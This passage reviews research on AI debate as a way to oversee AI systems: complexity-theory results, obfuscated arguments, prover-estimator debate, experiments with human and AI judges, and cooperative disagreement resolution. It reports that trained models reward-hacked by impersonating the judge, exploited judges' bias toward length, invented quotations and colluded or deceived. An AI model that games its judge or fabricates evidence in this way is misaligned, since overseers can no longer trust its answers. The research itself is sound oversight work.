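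Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to show how far this could go. They replace the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can handle the larger class NP. With two AIs, Alice wins if she can make a statement *x* such that the judge *H* accepts her answer to question *q* whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

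∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The symbols mean "there is an *x* such that for every *y*". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can also grow polynomially and the debaters play optimally, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which player would win a turn-limited game of Go if both played perfectly.

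The theorem assumes a judge that never makes mistakes and AIs with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know the true count for each half, which takes far too long to compute for very large ranges. Irving and colleagues say they don't expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should treat learning as central.

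*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) presents games in which an honest AI needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIs in these games have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. This loses much of the benefit of narrowing the debate.

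### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the game with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems, one of which was that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

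They could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number by repeating the process, which nobody has publicly done. If he guesses each time, the debate will almost certainly end on a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

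Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because Bob might convince the judge that his test is easier to check than her claims. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater relies on many claims, each of which is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. With enough of these claims, some are almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which.

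A long dishonest argument looks much the same as a long honest one to a judge who can check only a few steps. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. An honest argument of the same length would pass the same check, and the opponent could still say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge will therefore accept false conclusions by trusting such arguments or reject true ones by distrusting them.

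### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in response. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses points if she didn't.

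Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, one of them is wrong, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being right. If a person could check any step directly, Alice could pick one and bet that 90% is too low. She would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, so she would average zero. She would also average zero by betting that 90% is too high. She can expect to gain points only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

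Alice also scores when Bob's estimates in one round contradict those in the next. Bob keeps them consistent by giving a probability to each combination of right and wrong steps. Here he gives 10% to each of the ten cases in which exactly one step is wrong, which implies that each step has a 90% chance of being right and the whole argument has a 0% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find, without using vastly more computing power than Alice, estimates that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth.

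However, Bob could give the same estimates when all ten steps are right. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice would gain little by challenging any of them. With a hundred steps, he would be only one point off on each. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, and a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

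An argument that needs all ten steps has a *ρ* of 10. Suppose instead that Alice claims most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. To deny this, Bob would have to say that at least ten of those 40 point the other way. Even if he spread his doubt evenly across the 40, he would be 25 percentage points off on each, so this argument has a *ρ* of 4. Each round is worth *ρ* times as many points as the one before, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob, or the judge at the end, gives the right answer.

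If Alice has no stable argument, she can't win reliably even when she is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this as a limit on debate's usefulness rather than its safety, because debate then gives no answer instead of a false one.

Alice also has to know the right answers to her own subclaims, and the two AIs have to be similar in strength. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The computation that the proof allows Bob grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice could not list all 60 studies in one round.

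Barnes replied in the same discussion that the method doesn't solve the original examples, because it excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in their main theorem by changing the definition of stability, but the objection still applies. Under the new definition, the method takes less work than writing out the full argument when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but the two numbers are equal in a chain where every step is necessary.

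In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play this game on questions about long texts. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the behaviour the theory rewards and the behaviour training can find. But they started from a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a capable model would do.

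### Does debate help a judge?

In early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two AIs argue about a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later researchers used questions about long stories. Short debates didn't help people in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, longer debates worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser, as long as only the debaters could read the story. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, so some of the benefit probably came from finding the right passage rather than exposing bad reasoning.

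In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded models' views on moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate those questions. The models won more often when they argued for their own view, which supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a separate comparison, however, their arguments against their own view were rated better. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to favour.

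In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers tested people who lacked specialist knowledge but had the same access to information as the debaters. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, and selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one statement in three short turns.

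People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people in the debate group, that difference could be chance. The participants began below 50%, so a debate that only made them doubt their beliefs and guess would have produced about half of the gain. Answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate or a group discussion were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers were that confident.

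The results for AI judges were mixed:

| Judge, with no belief assigned | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it did with people. Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges were playing a role, so one that stuck to its false belief may just have been following its instructions.

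### When a weak judge can use a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that had all the information but were worse than the debaters at solving the problem. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer and there was no critic.

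The table shows how much debate improved the judge's F1 score, which here gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves instead of summarising what they were told.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
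| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when they had a critic. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell how much the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and the models' general ability each contributed. The third gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

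Debate helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers that judges accepted. This matters in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism may be enough for a developer who only wants to grade existing answers.

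### Training with debate

A model in training can learn what fools its judge, which it can't do in a one-off test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate prevents this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

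Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. With debate, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

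Without debate, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With debate, the solver did not do this and kept its accuracy, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures, although the gain was only 2.1 percentage points.

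The lasting accuracy matters more than those two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, since the debate version used a lower learning rate and spent half of its examples on the critic. But slower training alone doesn't easily explain why the impersonation never appeared.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because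 it received more reward for attacking them.

When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Adding a reply from the solver made this judge's verdicts more accurate, although the solver's replies also became more manipulative. Replies may therefore be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

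Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a judge can recalculate an answer. Judges may find it much harder to resist a persuasive argument about a research plan or a moral question.

### Judge hacking and panels of judges

Researchers call it judge hacking when debaters win by exploiting a judge's biases, and it can happen with human judges too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, and concluded that cognitive biases do compromise debate. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, a reader asked what happens if people always find gloomy claims less probable than cheerful ones. Irving replied that a systematic bias like this can break the method, because in the theory, the judge's final verdict counts as the truth.

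Debaters can shape a judge's impressions without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, what else the judge takes from the debate can vary. For instance, an AI could persuade the hydrogen company that a membrane meets its specification by saying either that 95% of samples passed or that one in 20 failed. Both statements are accurate, but they could give the company different impressions of the risk.

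One proposed defence is to use several judges, whose biases might cancel out. Carro and colleagues tried this with both people and models. When they combined the answers of small groups of people, weighting each answer by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

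Panels of AI judges did not benefit from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, an outnumbered copy that was right gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered copy that was wrong corrected itself 17.7% of the time.

With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The models on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting on the mixed panels.

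They also didn't test panels against debaters trained to win. Their debaters were given fixed statements to defend and had no chance to learn what would fool the judges. Training would reward a debater for finding biases that most of the panel shares, such as a preference for long criticisms, and voting would not cancel out those biases.

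## Should agents argue to win or to agree?

Debates within specialist teams and oversight debates read alike, but their designers want different things from them. An agent on a specialist team is supposed to concede when a colleague has the better argument, while an agent that concedes in an oversight debate loses.

| | Specialist team | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reach a better joint answer | Help a weaker judge tell which answer is right |
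| Choice of sides | Each agent starts from its own answer and may change it | The debaters choose in the original proposal, but experimenters assign sides in many tests |
| Reward | Usually none, only instructions to find a correct or agreed answer | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Decision | The agents themselves, a vote or a judge | The judge |
| Honesty | Every agent is trying to help | Either debater may lie, but the other can expose it |
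| Typical failure | The agents settle on a wrong answer | A debater misleads the judge, or neither debater can find the flaw |

Irving and colleagues considered a version of their game in which both debaters earn a reward if both are honest. They rejected it because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. They also let debaters choose the same answer, so that neither has to defend a false one.

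### Finding the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested what happens when the debaters may change their minds. They borrowed from human mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two strong models act as advisers to a weaker judge:

1. Each adviser answers a multiple-choice question alone. If they disagree, the discussion begins.
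2. Each reads the other's reasoning and looks for the crux. In practice, it lists every conflict between the two arguments and says which side is stronger on each.
3. Each updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes out its reasoning for the answer it now holds.
5. The discussion stops when the advisers agree, or after five turns. The judge then gives the final answer and may overrule an agreed one.

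One adviser starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, so the discussion can end in three ways. The advisers can agree on the right answer, agree on the wrong one (an agreement trap), or still disagree after the last turn.

In one example, the advisers had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and choose which of five values appears as an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, which appears in the solution (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, relying on 3 × 7 + 3, which also makes 24 but leaves out a 7. The crux of their disagreement is whether a solution may leave a number out.

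In the first turn, the advisers read each other's reasoning and swapped answers, so they still disagreed. They both switched back in the second turn. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 and Claude kept that answer, pointing out that GPT-4o's solution used only three numbers, but GPT-4o had changed its answer before it could read this. If Claude alone had switched in the first turn, the discussion would have ended at once in an agreement trap.

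### Why the advisers matter more than the judge

Let *T* be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth and *D* the share that end in disagreement. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability *a*. If the advisers still disagree, it picks one of their two answers with probability *d*, and that pick is right with probability *q*. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

*aT* + *dDq*.

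Agreement traps add nothing, unless the judge overrules the advisers and happens to find the right answer itself.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 607 of 619 completed discussions ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them, so *D* was about 2%. Replacing a judge that picks randomly between two answers with one that always picks correctly would have raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy depended almost entirely on *T*, which the advisers determine before the judge acts. In a debate between fixed positions, *D* is 100%, so accuracy depends entirely on the judge.

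The experiment used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level problems, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that exactly one of the two advisers had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
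| Debate between fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. As the formula predicts, it did about equally well with either judge, averaging 62.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 61.9% with Gemma. Debate averaged 51.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 46.8% with Gemma. Picking between the two advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%, so on average the debates didn't help these judges choose. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy also fell further after debate than any other judge's, so it is a poor model for testing what debate can do.

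The last row of the table shows that following the stronger adviser would have worked better on average than cooperation. With GPT-4o and Claude, cooperation also did worse than two advisers who never spoke to each other. But a company can follow the stronger adviser only if it knows which one that is.

A second experiment removed this advantage. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions until each adviser was right about half the time, so a judge who always followed the same adviser would score about 50%. Cooperation averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%. Cooperation therefore did help the judge find the right answer, and this result is the best evidence for it. But on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude averaged only about 35%, which is lower than the judge would have scored by tossing a coin.

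### How often the advisers fell into a trap

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, 229 of the 619 final answers were wrong. At most 14 of those could have come from discussions that ended in disagreement or from the judge overruling the advisers. So at least 35% of the answers the advisers agreed on were wrong, and the judge accepted almost all of them. The error rate would be lower on ordinary questions, because both advisers would answer many of them correctly from the start. But when the advisers had first disagreed on a question, their eventual agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

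The advisers' moves help explain this. One can calculate from the published counts how often each model switched answers in a turn, depending on whether its current answer was right.

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers almost every time, whether or not it was right. Claude switched less often, but whether it was right made hardly more difference. Kimi was much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, and its pair did best.

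Jiang and colleagues instead attribute success to calibration. They converted the advisers' stated confidence into probabilities (75% for high, 50% for medium and 25% for low) and took the average squared difference from the outcome, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score was 0.07 to 0.14 when an adviser ended a turn with the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it ended with the wrong one. But an adviser that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The reported scores mostly show that the advisers were confident whether they were right or wrong, so a judge could learn little from their confidence.

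Pressure to agree can lead agents to abandon correct answers. In the panels of AI judges that Carro and colleagues studied, 25.1% of outvoted judges changed their answer during discussion when consensus was optional, compared with 53.8% when it was compulsory. Among panels in which most judges started with a true belief about the topic, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% after a compulsory consensus.

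### Was it the cooperation that helped?

Jiang and colleagues' cooperation differed from their debates in the advisers' aim and in their freedom to concede. That freedom matters a great deal when the judge is weak, because it transfers the decision from a small model to two much stronger ones. The results for better judges fit this reading, since a judge that can weigh arguments loses the chance to do so if the advisers settle first. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, cooperation was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judge on each question set, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind for the two stronger judges.

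Reedi and colleagues varied whether prompts were selected for winning or for helping the judge, but their debaters always had to defend opposing answers. The prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for helping the judge, and lost less accuracy between the training questions and the new ones, by up to 13.94%. The setting also suited debate better, because the judge couldn't read the story under discussion. Together, the two studies suggest that letting agents concede may matter more than telling them to be cooperative. A direct test would have the advisers argue to win and then ask each one privately to choose the right answer.

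Cooperating also differs from seeking agreement. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers under three sets of instructions. Competing agents tried to convince a judge of opposite verdicts. Consensus-seeking agents revised their verdicts towards agreement. Collaborating agents had to add evidence the other had missed, criticise weak points on both sides and back their claims with quotations that a program could check against the text.

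Across six pairs of models, the average F2 score was 52.7 when the agents competed, 80.8 when they sought consensus and 83.4 when they collaborated. The better model in each pair averaged 82.0 alone. Competing agents often invented evidence or overstated their case, while consensus-seeking agents tended to repeat each other. A strong model with a weak partner often abandoned a correct verdict when seeking consensus.

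The gap between competition and the other two is large, but collaboration's lead over a single agent is not, and the F2 score may exaggerate it. F2 penalises a missed error more than a false alarm, so if 60% of the answers contained errors, a program that flagged every answer would score 88. The collaborating agents also had the quotation check, so their instructions weren't the only difference.

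Chen and colleagues offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as the alternatives, but its conclusion depends largely on its assumptions. The proof assumes that collaborating agents want to tell the judge as much as possible about the truth. It also assumes that competing agents reach the least helpful stable outcome, while the others reach the most helpful one.

### When an adviser is dishonest

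Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers follow their instructions and reason in good faith. They say that debate and cooperation are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they didn't test this, and cooperation may be more vulnerable. When advisers cooperate, a dishonest one can refuse to concede until the honest one does. Kimi, the steadiest of the four models, gave up a right answer in 27% of turns. If it did so at the same rate against an opponent that never conceded, it would give in within five turns 79% of the time. The judge would then see two advisers in agreement. In a debate, the honest adviser would still be objecting at the end, although the judge might not believe it.

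Kenton and colleagues tested debate against a mild form of dishonesty. They told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, then trained it with a critic as usual. The model learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers made it easier to win. Accuracy also recovered in training without a critic, but debate kept the judge reliable for longer. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

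### What an assigned opponent can find

The questions Jiang and colleagues selected don't include the most worrying case for a team, in which every agent starts with the same wrong answer. Their procedure would never begin in that case, because there would be no disagreement to resolve. An agent assigned to oppose the others would still have to look for a flaw.

The 24 puzzle shows how that duty can help. Claude abandoned the right answer after reading GPT-4o's argument once when it was free to switch, but when it had to defend 3/7 in a debate, it looked for a flaw in the rival solution and told the judge in the fourth round that 21 + 3 used only three numbers. This is a single example, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent trying to agree can stop checking an argument once it seems reasonable, while an opponent has to keep looking for errors.

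Opposition only helps with flaws that the opponent can recognise. Suppose the hydrogen company's agents endorse 100 flawed designs, and a reviewing agent knows enough to recognise the flaw in 70 of them. It might notice 20 of those flaws if asked for its opinion and 50 if told to attack the design. Either way, it would miss the 30 it can't recognise. If the agents all believe that wind power doesn't affect membranes, the opponent will probably attack the cost estimates instead. It might suggest that varying power wears the membrane out, simply because it was told to object, but without evidence the judge couldn't distinguish this from any other speculative objection.

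Assigned opponents can also be unconvincing. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a study of AI agents that challenge designers, cites research in which people told to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for points they didn't believe. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned AI models to defend or criticise political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make the defender abandon its role, while the critic was more likely to stay in role. This suggests assigning an agent to attack an answer, but not forcing another to defend an answer it judges to be wrong.

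The critic that Elasky and colleagues studied could either agree with the answer or attack it. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

### What each could borrow

Once a team of specialist agents agreed, a critic that had not taken part in the discussion could look for faults in their answer, and the judge could read its criticism before accepting the answer. Nobody has tested this addition to Jiang and colleagues' procedure. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that it would work only if the critic were better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims.

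Teams could also make it harder for agents to concede. *Free-MAD* (2025) instructs agents to identify specific errors, ignore how many others hold an answer, and keep their own conclusion if they can't tell who is right. But instructions may not be enough. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to resist agreement, the judge got 84 of 126 questions right, compared with 85 under the normal instructions and 86 when they told GPT-4o to seek agreement. An untested alternative is to let an adviser adopt the other's answer only after it names an error in its own reasoning and a program or another agent confirms that error. Claude could not have given up 3/7 under that rule, because its calculation contained no error.

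Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer also affects how often it gives in. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a small Qwen model gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Measurements of internal activity showed that some agents still represented the premise behind their original answer after giving in, though this doesn't prove that they believed it. A team could therefore keep each agent's first answer visible to it, collect private answers as well as public ones, as Mansuri and colleagues did, and show both to the judge. It is unknown whether a judge would make good use of the private answers.

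Oversight debate could adopt the search for a crux, though this too is untested. Each debater would first name the premise that, if false, would defeat its own case, and the judge would focus on those two premises. A dishonest debater might name a premise that is true but irrelevant, so its opponent should be able to challenge the choice.

Giving debaters a shared reward looks less promising. When Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw in preliminary runs, training went no better than without a critic. The rules could instead let a debater concede a minor point without penalty while keeping the contest over the main answer zero-sum.

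To compare these designs fairly, researchers would have to include questions that both advisers get wrong and discussions in which one adviser tries to mislead the other. They would also have to give each design the same amount of computation, since five turns of discussion followed by a critic take more than a critic alone.
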